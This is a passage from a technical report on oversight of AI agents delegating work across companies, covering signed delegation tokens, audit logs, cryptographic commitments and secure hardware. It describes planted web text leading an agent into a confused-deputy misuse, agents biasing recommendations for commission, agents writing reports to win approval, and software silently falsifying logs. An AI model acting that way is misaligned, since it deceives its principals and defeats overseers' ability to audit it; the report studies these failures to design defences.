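Eon's solution was an extension that attaches a structured record to each answer. The record includes the query the remote agent ran, the definitions it used, its sources and their age, and any caveats. Readers can open the record to check the answer. The central agent also uses it to qualify what it tells them, and judges how current an answer is by its oldest source. If B's agent did the same and combined yesterday's credit report with a price list from March, A's agent would warn the buyer that some of the information dated from March.

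This is close to what a buyer needs to check a factual claim. It works well for a count of successful tasks, because someone can read the query and see what was counted, but no query can show why B's agent gave price less weight than reliability.

Eon's software silently drops a malformed record and still displays the answer. Schifter argues that two separately maintained agents often disagree about the format, and that users should not lose an answer because of it. That is sensible inside one company, but between companies, A should get a visible warning that the record is missing. Otherwise, B could avoid scrutiny by sending records that A's software cannot read.

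Errors were also lost because a failed remote call often produced an event with an error message but no content, and the central agent's software could drop it. The central agent then answered from whatever it already had, as if the call had not failed. Eon now turns every error into text that the model can read. In the boxes purchase, a failed credit check could be lost too, and B's agent could recommend a supplier without the result. The recommendation would look normal, but a log of the failed call would show the problem.

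To show who is asking, Eon puts the user's identity in the context ID, a label that A2A uses to group related messages. The remote agent extracts the user's name and reads Eon's data catalogue with that user's access token, so the answer includes only what the user's role allows. Under version 1.0 of A2A, clients should not send a context ID they created themselves unless they understand how the server will process it. Eon meets this condition because it owns both the client and the server. Even if A and B agreed on a format, B would need a signed credential to prove that A's buyer had authorised anything, because a name in a label is not proof.

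Eon also ran into the problem with session IDs that Mishra and Sharad describe. In long conversations, the history eventually exceeded what the remote agent's model could take in at once, and the agent's answers began to fail. Eon added a counter to the session part of the context ID to start a fresh conversation for the same user. An investigator who grouped events by context ID would therefore split one person's work into several parts. Eon can put them back together because it knows how it built the ID.

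### What a complete log leaves open

Suppose A, B and C solve all of these problems, so that every event has a delegation ID, C's work points back to A's order, and an auditor can read all three companies' logs. The auditor can then establish what each agent did and for whom.

Such a log can also show that an agent has gone beyond its task. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then a table of employees' pay, and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. Software can flag the pay table as a new kind of data and check whether anyone widened the agent's authority before it read the table, but the flag would not show why the agent read it.

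The order of events can rule out some explanations. If B's agent says it rejected the rival because of C's credit report, but sent its recommendation at 10:02 and received the report at 10:05, the report cannot have been the reason. A report that arrived at 9:58 could have been the reason, but the agent might have made the same choice without it.

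## Can signed credentials carry authority between companies without exposing their systems?

Signed credentials can carry limited authority from one company to another without giving either company access to the other's systems. But they usually reveal which companies are in the delegation chain, and hiding the companies' identities also leaves overseers with less information.

A delegation ID in a log helps an auditor afterwards, but company C has to decide whether to serve company B's agent before doing any work. To decide, C needs proof of the customer's permission that B could not have forged.

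### The confused deputy

Suppose B's contract with C lets B order a full credit file on any company, but the box purchase needs only a basic check on two suppliers. If B's agent calls C with B's own credentials, C sees a request from B and nothing about company A. C will supply whatever B's contract covers, including a full file on one of A's competitors.

Planted text on a supplier's web page could lead B's agent to order that file. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority misuses it for someone with less. The supplier could not order the file itself, but B's agent can, and C cannot tell that the request is unrelated to A's order.

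It would be worse for A to lend B its own credentials. Passing a user's ordinary token down a chain gives every agent all of that user's privileges (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026, *CAPMAS*). C's records would also show A as the source of everything B's agent did.

C therefore needs a credential that shows both whom B is acting for and what B may do for them.

### Exchanging one token for another

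OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues a token, a digital pass that a program shows to the service it wants to use. An extension to OAuth, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets a program swap a token it has received for one that works elsewhere. It is a formal internet standard, also known as RFC 8693. In the boxes purchase, the exchange could go as follows:

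1. A's purchasing agent sends B's agent a request with a token. The token names A's buyer as the subject, the person for whom everyone is acting, and A's purchasing agent as the actor.
2. B's agent sends this token to the authorization server, along with a token that proves its own identity, and asks for one to use at C.
3. The server checks both tokens. If the first contains a "may_act" entry, which names a party allowed to act for the buyer, the server can check B's agent against it.
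4. The server issues a token for C. The buyer is still the subject, B's agent is the current actor, and A's purchasing agent is now an earlier actor.
5. C's agent checks the token and starts the credit check. If it needs data from a company register, it repeats the exchange.

The token that C's agent shows the register would include these entries, with the earliest actor innermost:

```
{
  "aud": "company register",
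  "sub": "A's buyer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "C's credit agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "B's sourcing agent",
      "act": { "sub": "A's purchasing agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the standard requires the register to base its decision only on the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The register may therefore consider the buyer and C's agent, but it may not refuse the request because it passed through B. The earlier names are useful mainly to an auditor.

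B's agent can ask for a smaller scope, meaning a shorter list of permitted actions, and Jones and colleagues suggest using scope to limit abuse. But this is optional, and the server may issue a new token with the same scope as the old one. It does so in the standard's delegation example, where the new token also expires almost an hour after the old one. The two tokens are not linked after the exchange, so if A cancels B's authority, C's token may keep working until it expires.

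Token exchange can record the original chain in nested entries, but the server decides whether to include them. The record is also only as reliable as the server, because the agents named in it do not sign it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) goes too far in saying that token exchange leaves no record of the chain.

The three companies must also trust the same server or link their separate ones. AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, explains in its post *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* that someone usually has to register each agent at each partner's server, exchange a secret and look after it. An internet draft would let a server look up an agent's details at a web address instead. McGuinness (2026) adds in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards don't consistently describe delegated actors across different kinds of token.

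### Tokens that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that each hand-off may pass on only part of the authority received. Some tokens enforce this rule with cryptography, and their holders can narrow the authority they carry without contacting a server.

One such token is the macaroon, a design from 2014. Suppose A lets B's agent spend up to 10,000 euros from A's purchasing account on samples and background checks before the main order. B's agent needs C only for credit checks. A's payment service holds a secret key and uses the HMAC function, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short signature. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature, but nobody can work out the key from the signature. Each signature becomes the key for the next one.

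| Step | Entry added to the token | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| A's payment service creates the token | "order 123" | s0 = HMAC(secret, "order 123") |
| A limits it and gives it to B | "purchases up to 10,000 euros" | s1 = HMAC(s0, "purchases up to 10,000 euros") |
| B limits it further and gives it to C | "credit checks only" | s2 = HMAC(s1, "credit checks only") |

C's agent receives all three entries but only the last signature, s2. If it tries to spend 9,000 euros on office furniture, the payment service recalculates the signatures from its secret and finds that s2 is correct, but refuses the payment because furniture is not a credit check. If C's agent deletes "credit checks only" from the list, the recalculation ends at s1, which does not match s2. The agent would need s1 to make the shorter list valid and cannot work it out from s2, so it can add restrictions but not remove them.

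However, B still holds s1 and could have given C the whole 10,000 euros. Attenuation stops B from passing on more than it received, but B decides how much of that to pass on.

Veski and colleagues try to solve this by limiting what the token permits before any agent starts work. In their system, CAPMAS, a small model reads the user's request and selects the privileges that seem relevant. It took less than 20 milliseconds and captured the right ones perfectly in about 90% of cases. Delegation was about 30 times faster than with OAuth token exchange, because agents did not have to contact a server at each step. But CAPMAS assumes a single network, one central identity provider and non-malicious agent software, so these results do not show how it would work between companies A, B and C.

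Macaroons are also weak between companies because checking one requires the secret key, and anyone with the key can forge tokens. This is fine while only A's payment service checks them. If C wanted to check a token before starting work, A would have to share the key or answer a query from C each time.

Biscuit, a newer design, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which C can check but not create. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a Biscuit token as a sequence of signed blocks that can carry rules in a small logic language. Veski and colleagues chose macaroons because Biscuit tokens are larger and take more computation. In both designs, whoever checks the restrictions must be able to read them. C could therefore learn that A has 10,000 euros to spend, which might affect the price C quotes.

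### Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash builds the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) on Biscuit tokens. The person or system that starts the chain signs the token's first block, which sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-offs. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and states the purpose. The agent that does the work can finish with a completion record containing the cost and a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. When the agents use A2A, the token travels in the task's metadata.

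In one of Prakash's examples, an agent with a $5.00 budget and access to every tool delegates $0.50 and two tools to a research agent. That agent delegates $0.10 and a single search tool to a temporary agent. The temporary agent's completion record lists a cost of $0.03.

Each token's budget is a ceiling, not a running balance. B's agent could give C and two other companies each a token for 10,000 euros, and all three would be valid. A's payment service would have to track the total spent itself.

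The protocol adds little overhead. A token with five hand-offs is smaller than 2.5 kilobytes and takes less than a millisecond to check. In a trial with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran that trial only ten times and did all the tests on one computer.

Prakash also tried six attacks, 100 times each, on AIP and on ordinary signed tokens.

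| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the permission | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delegate more times than allowed | Blocked | Missed |
| Reuse an expired token | Blocked | Blocked |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delegate without stating a purpose | Blocked | Missed |
| Alter the token | Blocked | Blocked |

AIP blocked all 600 attempts, but this is closer to six tests than 600 because software normally responds the same way each time the same fault occurs. Ordinary tokens failed to stop two attacks because they have no rules about the number of hand-offs or the stated purpose. AIP's purpose rule is easy to satisfy, since it rejects an empty field but would accept "for reliability".

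The completion record matters most for oversight. If C's agent records that it completed a credit check for $3, its signature proves that it made this claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim could still be false. Prakash lets the delegating agent or an outside party add a signature after checking the result, but does not require them to.

AIP is a research proposal with working code in two programming languages, but Prakash has not deployed it in production. It has no working way to cancel tokens and relies on them expiring within an hour, so a two-day supplier search would need dozens of renewals.

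### InterSAGE and AGNTCY

InterSAGE, which Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *InterSAGE*, starts from each agent's identity. A registry signs a card that ties the agent to its developer, code, operator and place of deployment, and sets the most it may ever do. When two agents meet, each signs a random number to prove that it holds the key belonging to its card. Their session is then limited to permissions that both cards include and that the responding agent's own policy allows:

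session permissions = responder's policy ∩ (A's maximum ∩ B's maximum)

Suppose A's card lets its agent search for suppliers, order credit checks and place orders, while B's card lets its agent search for suppliers, order credit checks and read price lists. Both cards allow searching and credit checks. If B's policy limits new customers to searching, and A is a new customer, the session allows only searching. A mistake in B's policy cannot add a permission that either card lacks.

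But the design is poorly suited to a delegation chain across companies. An agent can delegate only to agents within the same organisation, so A cannot pass its authority to B. When B's agent then meets C's, their permissions depend only on B's and C's cards, and A's limits do not apply. The confused deputy problem could then recur. The overlap rule also seems too strict, because A may hire B precisely to do something A's own agent is not allowed to do.

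InterSAGE also reveals a lot, because the responding agent sees everything on the requester's card. B would learn who built A's agent and who operates it. Zou and colleagues leave selective disclosure for later. They call their security analysis a proof, but InterSAGE is still only a design, and they postpone formal verification, performance measurements and attack tests.

AGNTCY is the furthest along of the three, though only part of its design has been built. It has released signed badges that let C check who published B's agent without a prior relationship with B. It has also released access rules that a company can attach to its agents, which list the tools each agent may use and the uses that need a person's approval. The approver gets a notification showing the calling agent, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool. AGNTCY reports no measured costs or attack tests.

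These rules work where an agent calls a tool through MCP, because the request names the tool. They do not yet work between A's agent and B's, because an A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so B's agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which A's agent would declare the operation, such as "search for suppliers". If the text then asked B's agent to place an order, B's agent could refuse. The declaration could only narrow what A's agent was already allowed to request, since otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it.

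AGNTCY also proposes a token that applies to a single task and expires with it. A2A can pause a task for authorisation, but it does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to cancel it. AGNTCY has published an example token, with nested actors like those above, but does not issue such tokens yet.

### Hiding who supplies whom

A full chain would show C that A is looking for boxes and that B is doing the search. C could then offer its services to A directly, or sell that information to one of A's competitors. *PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in lending, where borrowing rights pass through several intermediaries. A loan manager who sees the whole chain might bypass an intermediary to keep more of the fees, or reject an eligible loan because the chain suggests a link to a sensitive country.

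Wang and colleagues want to prevent that second outcome, but an overseer may see it as proper caution. Wang and colleagues do say required risk checks should remain, so the dispute is about information beyond those checks.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June 2026 internet draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, gives the most detailed plan for controlling this disclosure. Under the draft, the authorization server can disclose the full chain of actors, a selected part of it or only the current actor. The table compares these options with other ways of hiding companies' identities in the token that B's agent shows C.

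| Method | What C can learn | What an overseer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | That A's agent delegated to B's | Nothing |
| Selected part of the chain | Only the names the server discloses | C's monitor cannot tell how many companies are missing |
| Current actor only | That B's agent is asking | C cannot refuse because of who is behind B |
| Pairwise identifiers, a different code name for A at each company | That the same unnamed customer has returned | Monitors at two companies cannot tell that they serve the same customer |
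| Selective disclosure, in which B reveals only some of the signed facts | For example, that the permission covers credit checks, but not A's budget | Whatever B leaves out |
| Wang and colleagues' proof-carrying credentials | That B's authority comes from a valid chain | The proof gives an investigator no names to follow |

The methods must be combined carefully. Removing A's purchasing agent from the chain achieves little if the token still names A's buyer as the subject, so the buyer needs a code name too. The draft also gives every chain an identifier that stays the same at each hand-off. Like a shared trace ID, this identifier would let A and C match their records, even if the token used only code names.

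Hiding names from C also does not hide them from the authorization server. If B runs the server, B learns little, because it already knows both A and C. But if many companies share a server, its operator could learn who supplies whom across a whole market.

Showing only the current actor works best when C doesn't need to know more. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a bank's payment process, where the fraud-scoring service needs to identify only the sanctions-screening service that called it. But the bank runs the whole process and can reconstruct it later, whereas no single company can do that for the boxes purchase. Showing only the current actor would also not be enough if C had to screen its customers' customers for sanctions.

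The draft's "verified" options offer a compromise. Each agent signs a statement about its own hand-off, and the server links these statements with cryptographic fingerprints so that later changes can be detected. C might see only B's name, while an auditor with the signed statements could rebuild the chain. The simpler "declared" options require trusting the server and assuming that no agent colludes with its own company's server, which A's auditor may not want to assume about B.

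It also matters who signs. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways of recording hand-offs between companies. If only the receiving company signs, someone who steals its key can forge a record of a hand-off. That key alone is not enough if the sending company must sign too. For the same reason, the sending company's signature would stop the receiving company from claiming a permission it was never given.

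For the boxes purchase, it is probably best to show C only the current actor and keep the signed statements for an auditor, because C can check a supplier's credit without A's name. However, someone has to keep the statements and the keys needed to check them, possibly for years. The draft is a proposal from employees of four companies, and no standards body has adopted it.

Wang and colleagues' method hides more by replacing the chain in the credential with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid chain exists and that each step only narrowed the authority. The companies that use and check the credential know whom they are dealing with directly, but they don't have to learn how many companies came earlier. The proof is about 7.3 kilobytes however long the chain is, and checking it takes 35 to 36 milliseconds. That is nearly fifty times as long as AIP needs for five hand-offs, but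 still short compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. A version designed to resist quantum computers has a proof of about 158 kilobytes and needs about a second for each new delegation.

Selective disclosure along a whole chain is less mature. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that no standard exists for combining each step's disclosures into one proof without letting anyone reconstruct the hidden parts. It also considers it an open question how much of the chain must be visible for accountability. A and B would therefore have to agree in their contract which names an auditor can recover.

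### Permission and motive

A valid token shows only that someone permitted an action, not that the action was wise, that the buyer intended it or that the agent's reasons were honest. Prasad and colleagues warn that a valid chain does not make the content of a request safe or correct. Zou and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised powers from InterSAGE's scope, and Prakash excludes it from AIP's.

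In the box purchase, A authorises B's agent to compare suppliers and recommend one. If the agent recommends the more expensive supplier to earn the commission, it is still acting within that authority, and every signature in the chain is valid.

Tokens that permit each action separately also do not prevent a harmful task from being split into harmless pieces. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that records a session's history and rejects forbidden combinations of actions, but A, B and C would each have only part of that history.

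A person's approval also has limits. If A's buyer approves a credit check on supplier Y, C can verify the action and the supplier's name. But according to AGNTCY, the buyer's wider objective is written in ordinary prose, so no service can automatically check a request against it.

A could turn one question about motive into a rule by allowing B's agent to recommend only suppliers that pay B nothing. A signed token could carry that rule to every company in the chain. But whoever enforces the rule would have to know which suppliers pay B, and that information is in B's private accounts.

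## Can an auditor check private records without passing them on?

An auditor can read company B's private records and give company A only a verdict. Short cryptographic fingerprints can show whether B changed the records after the event, but they can't reveal an entry that B never made, so the auditor also needs records that someone other than B wrote.

### When B vouches for C

Tomašev and colleagues propose a general framework for delegation between agents. It describes five dimensions of monitoring, each with a lighter and a more intensive option.

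| Dimension | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Check the final recommendation | Follow the steps that led to it |
| Observability | Infer progress from side effects, such as changed files | Ask the agent for its status, or receive live updates |
| Transparency | See only inputs and outputs | Inspect reasoning and memory |
| Privacy | B shows A its data | B proves facts about the data without showing it |
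| Topology | A monitors only B | A also relies on signed reports about C |

Topology is the hardest of these in a delegation chain, because A has no contract with C, and B may not want A to know that C exists. The framework uses transitive accountability, in which B monitors C and sends A a short signed report along with B's own updates. In the paper's example, the report gives a completed subtask a quality score of 0.87 and lists the computing time it used. A then only has to judge how well B monitors C, and a trusted third party can certify B's monitoring.

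This protects C's methods, but B's signature proves only that B sent the report. Suppose C's agent finds that its accounts for the rival supplier are out of date. The warning has to pass through C's, B's and A's agents to reach A's buyer. If each agent independently passes on such a warning 90% of the time, it reaches the buyer about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

B also has an interest in a favorable report. It chose C, and under the framework it is responsible to A for C's failures, so reporting C's mistake could expose B to a claim. If B passed on only half of the faults it heard about, the buyer would learn of 41% of all faults.

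The relays may not be independent either. If all three agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same kinds of fault. More faults might then reach the buyer than the 73% suggests, but another reviewer running the same model would catch few of the rest.

Certification helps if B is careless, but it doesn't remove B's motive. Under the framework, B is also supposed to forward C's own signed statement about the work. B could not alter that statement unnoticed but could still leave it out. Forwarding it would also reveal C to A.

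### A reason the auditor can test

B's agent may also write its summary only to win approval, a problem that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes. An agent that succeeds by getting approval learns what its supervisor accepts, which only approximates the task. When agents supervise other agents, the resulting errors accumulate unnoticed. The paper recommends keeping reasons in a form that anyone with the right to see them can retrieve. An auditor could then read C's record directly instead of relying on B's account.

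Each record should also state what would have changed the decision. B's agent might write that it rejected the rival because C rated the rival's finances at 30 out of 100, and that it would have chosen the rival if the rating had been 60 or above.

The paper proposes a two-part test of such a record. First, a reader who has seen only the record predicts what the agent would do if a particular fact were different. The auditor then gives the original request to the same version of the model twice, once unchanged and once with the new fact, without showing it the record. In the boxes purchase, the auditor might try these changes:

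| Change | Prediction from the record | What a different result might mean |
|---|---|---|
| C rates the rival at 75 | The agent switches to the rival | The credit rating was not the real reason |
| B's prompt no longer mentions its commission | No change | The commission influenced the choice |
| The rival has a new logo | No change | The agent's choices are unstable |

This test suits confidential work because the auditor can run it on B's premises and tell A only the result. It also doesn't need the raw reasoning trace, which many vendors never receive. But B must keep the original request, and the old model version must remain available. Agents can choose differently on identical runs, so the auditor would have to repeat each run. A correct prediction shows that the record matches the agent's behaviour, but C's rating could still be inaccurate.

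Nobody has run the test on the paper's own cases. Early evidence also suggests that agents and people fill in such records badly. In an audit of ten stated conditions from the author's own practice, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong, but none specified what would reverse the decision. For example, an auditor has nothing to vary in "If this is wrong, we lose a week of deliveries."

### Committing to a record without showing it

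The auditor also has to know that B did not write the reasons after A complained. A commitment shows this by fixing the record at the time of the purchase, without revealing it. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint.

Suppose the record has four steps: A's request, a price list, C's credit report and the recommendation.

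1. B's system adds a long random number to each step and hashes the result, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It hashes these in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4). It then combines the pairs into one fingerprint, root = H(h12, h34). This structure is a Merkle tree.
3. B sends A the root with the recommendation. A stores it but cannot work out any of the steps from it.
4. Six months later, an auditor asks for the credit report. B hands over the report, its random number, h4 and h12.
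5. The auditor calculates h3 from the report, then h34 and the root, and compares the result with A's copy.

If the two roots match, B committed to this report before A placed the order. The auditor has learned nothing about the price list, and A has seen none of the steps.

The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, someone who had the hash of "commission: 4%" could hash every plausible percentage until one matched.

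Opening one step of even a huge record requires only a short proof, because doubling the number of steps adds just one hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Website security certificates already depend on public logs of this kind.

A has to hold the root, because B could otherwise rewrite the whole record and calculate a new root. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions, only a copy kept elsewhere can expose such a rewrite. The system also lets a company erase the contents of old entries but keep their hashes. B could therefore delete a salesperson's phone number without breaking the chain, although the auditor could no longer read the entry.

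### A false record can pass every check

A commitment fixes whatever B's system wrote, whether or not it was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, then made the agent's software falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

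Records can also lose content without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the software rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, Dai and colleagues found 19 whose records looked complete but were missing rejected replies.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor cannot rule out unlogged actions by examining B's log more closely. B's agent might have done only what the log lists, or it might also have sent A's order to a competitor without logging it. The log, signatures and root would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict. If the auditor confirms that the agent behaved properly, the verdict is wrong in the second case.

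Some papers acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that can disclose single events from an encrypted record, explicitly does not promise that every event reaches the recorder. *Mandato* (2026) is less careful in claiming that an auditor can verify the completeness of its log without trusting the operator, since that can be true only of the entries that reached the log.

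### Receipts from the other side

The missing evidence has to come from another party to the exchange. When B's agent asks C for a credit check, C also knows about the request. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and post it to a public log.

In the boxes purchase, the access token that B's agent shows C could include A's encryption key, and C would then encrypt its receipts for A. Suppose B's record contains one credit check on the rival, with a poor result, but A holds two receipts from C, the second for a check that B's record omits. A receipt contains hashes of the request and the reply, so the auditor can ask C for the missing report and confirm that it is the right one. If that report was favourable, B should have to explain why its record omits the check.

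Receipts addressed to A would reveal that B uses C. The token could carry the auditor's key instead of A's, so that A could count the receipts but not read them. The unencrypted part of each receipt would still identify the service that signed it, so B would need to remove that part before giving A the receipts, or give the receipts to the auditor instead.

Figuera's receipts add little overhead. Each is under half a kilobyte and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create, not counting the time to send it to the log. The bigger obstacle is that nobody uses the system, because services like C have little reason to issue receipts unless customers demand them. C could also collude with B, and the operator of a public log could return some receipts and withhold others.

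Comparing records with a second record is a much better way to detect alterations than reading them carefully. Dai and colleagues altered records in one place and asked AI models to spot the changes. The model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. In another set of runs, software that compared records with a ledger kept outside the agent's software caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

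That ledger recorded what passed between the agent's software and the model, and it matched the model provider's stored copy exactly. This matters for B because the developer of B's model is the only outside company involved when B weighs a commission against a price. The developer's copy may therefore be the only independent record of that step, and it may include raw reasoning that B never received.

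Even two good records may not answer an auditor's question. In a teaching example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the record that would have shown who sent it.

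### How many records to open

An auditor cannot read every record and must know what counts as a bad one before choosing which to read. Zhao recommends fixing four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is impartial" is too vague to meet this standard, but "In 2026, our agent recommended a supplier that pays us only when its quote was the lowest" could meet it if the auditor can get the quotes and a list of payments from someone other than B. A precise claim also protects B, because the auditor has no reason to open records unrelated to it.

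Suppose B handled 10,000 orders last year and 20 of its recommendations broke this rule. The chance of finding at least one depends on how the auditor chooses:

| What the auditor checks | Chance of finding at least one bad record |
|---|---|
| 300 orders at random | 46% |
| 300 at random, recognising only half of the bad records it reads | 26% |
| 1,390 at random | 95% |
| 300 at random from 1,000 high-risk orders that include all 20 bad ones | Over 99.9% |

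The first row is calculated from the share of records the auditor doesn't read. A sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing any given bad record, so it misses all 20 about 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time. A clean sample is therefore weak reassurance. Even with 100 bad records, the auditor would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

The last row shows that choosing which orders to read can matter more than reading more of them. Here, the high-risk orders are those in which B's agent rejected a cheaper quote. The auditor should still draw some orders from the other 9,000, because B might otherwise learn which ones are safe to manipulate.

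The auditor must select the orders after B has committed to its records, and B must produce the record of every order selected. Otherwise B could alter the selected records or claim to have lost the bad ones. The auditor can also compare B's list of orders with the roots its customers hold, which would reveal an order missing from the list.

Sampling suits a company that handles thousands of orders. If A placed only five of them, a 3% sample would most likely include none. A could learn from the audit how reliable B is in general, but it would have to ask specifically for the record of its own boxes. Software in protected hardware might one day check every order without a person reading any.

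### Three drafts that apply these ideas

Three proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would give companies common formats for such evidence. All three are individual drafts, which anyone may submit, and none is an IETF standard.

*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes an A2A extension for signed messages that state what the receiver may use them for and can carry an expiry date. The messages travel in encrypted sessions that companies relaying the traffic cannot read. If B's agent wrote that the rival was close to insolvency, A could prove years later that B's agent had signed those words. The draft's third revision is dated 1 August 2026 and expires on 2 February 2027. The extension has one open-source implementation, which runs on a small public network.

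The encryption does not enforce the stated purpose. A could decrypt a message marked for this order and use it to negotiate with another supplier. According to Chapman, the signed terms turn "an undetectable breach into an attributable one", though someone still has to discover the misuse.

Two features of the draft could hinder oversight. A monitor placed between the companies could no longer read the messages, so A would have to monitor them inside its own system. Receivers must also delete a message's contents when the message expires, unless the law requires keeping them. If B set its messages to expire after a week, A would have to delete evidence that an auditor might need. The companies should agree on an expiry date later than the last possible audit.

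McCarthy-Howe's *VCON Generation Provenance* proposes a record of how a model produced a piece of text, for use in vCon, a format for storing conversations. The record identifies the model and the time, and can include hashes of the prompt, the inputs and the output. B could remove a confidential prompt and leave its hash, and an auditor who later obtained a copy of the prompt could use the hash to confirm that it was the original. The prompt cannot be recovered from the hash if every copy is gone. The presentation calls the record "an assertion, not proof of origin", since the company that produced the text also writes the record. The draft is a first version, and McCarthy-Howe was asking the IETF's vCon group whether it would adopt the draft.

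*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) comes closest to recording why an agent acted. It links an action to the permission for it and to the source of the belief behind it. Suppose B's agent read "the rival has stopped taking orders" on a competitor's web page and stored it. The agent's memory system should quarantine text from such a source, and an auditor could check whether the agent relied on it anyway. This check would help detect planted instructions, but it would not show how the agent weighed one honest source against another.

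The draft warns that tamper-evidence "is not honesty". It is a first version from July 2026, intended as information and not as a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027. It also builds on other individual drafts, so B would need several unfinished formats to use it.

### Who opens the records, and when

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the companies agree in advance on how often B reports, whether a third party may inspect its data, and what stays private. For sensitive work, they suggest a trusted service that gives A anonymised statements about progress instead of raw logs. If A has no legal right to an audit, it has only the access its contract provides.

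B is the natural holder of its own records, since moving them gives them another place to leak from. Removing names first does not fully protect them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. But if B holds the only copy, it could delete a damaging record and accept a complaint about poor record-keeping instead. One compromise is for a custodian to store an encrypted copy while the auditor holds the key, so that neither can read it alone.

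Retention periods may be too short for either arrangement. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. If B's developer deletes its copy after 30 days, the best independent record will be gone when an auditor arrives after six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that even a six-month legal minimum may run out before anyone notices a slow-building attack. For a year's supply of boxes, the companies would need to keep records for the year and for some time afterwards.

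Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies using their models keep complete logs, including reasoning traces, for an initial period, and longer if an investigation requires it. They also suggest keeping logs longer where agents can make purchases. To limit disclosure, they propose including redacted logs in the first report of an incident and giving investigators fuller ones only if the case merits it.

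A and B could agree on several triggers for opening records, such as a random selection each quarter, a receipt with no matching entry, or a complaint from A. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B put down a deposit before starting work and that A match it if it wants to dispute the result. A matching deposit would discourage A from inventing complaints to see B's records, but it could also deter a small customer with a valid complaint. An error discovered after the dispute period affects only B's reputation.

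Whoever pays the auditor may influence the result. If B chooses the auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. If A chooses the auditor, B may fear that its supplier list will reach A. It would be better for an outside body to choose the auditor and pay it the same fee whatever the verdict, using money from a fixed charge on each order B's customers place. Zhao advises buyers to ask whether an auditor they appoint can obtain the records.

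An audit usually comes too late to stop a bad order, but the prospect of one can still change B's behaviour. If a biased recommendation earns B $2,000 and the auditor checks 3% of orders, a penalty above about $67,000 makes the bias unprofitable, provided the auditor recognises it. The penalty deters B only if B knows what its agent is doing. If a supplier's planted text has taken over the agent, B did not choose the bias, and the audit can only help find out what happened.

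## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proofs check reasoning that no outsider reads?

Secure hardware can run an agreed monitor on company B's reasoning traces and give company A only the verdict. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular text. Neither method ensures that the monitor's judgement is correct, and some current processors have flaws that would let a determined vendor fake the result.

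A monitor in protected hardware could check every recommendation before A acts on it, without anyone having to read a trace. An auditor, by contrast, reads a sample of records months later.

### A verdict without the trace

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. It keeps out the machine's other software, including the operating system, and encrypts the memory it uses. It also offers remote attestation, which lets someone far away check which program is running inside. As Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain, the TEE hashes the program's code and signs the hash together with a random number chosen by whoever is checking:

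attestation = Sign(secret key, hash of the code, random number)
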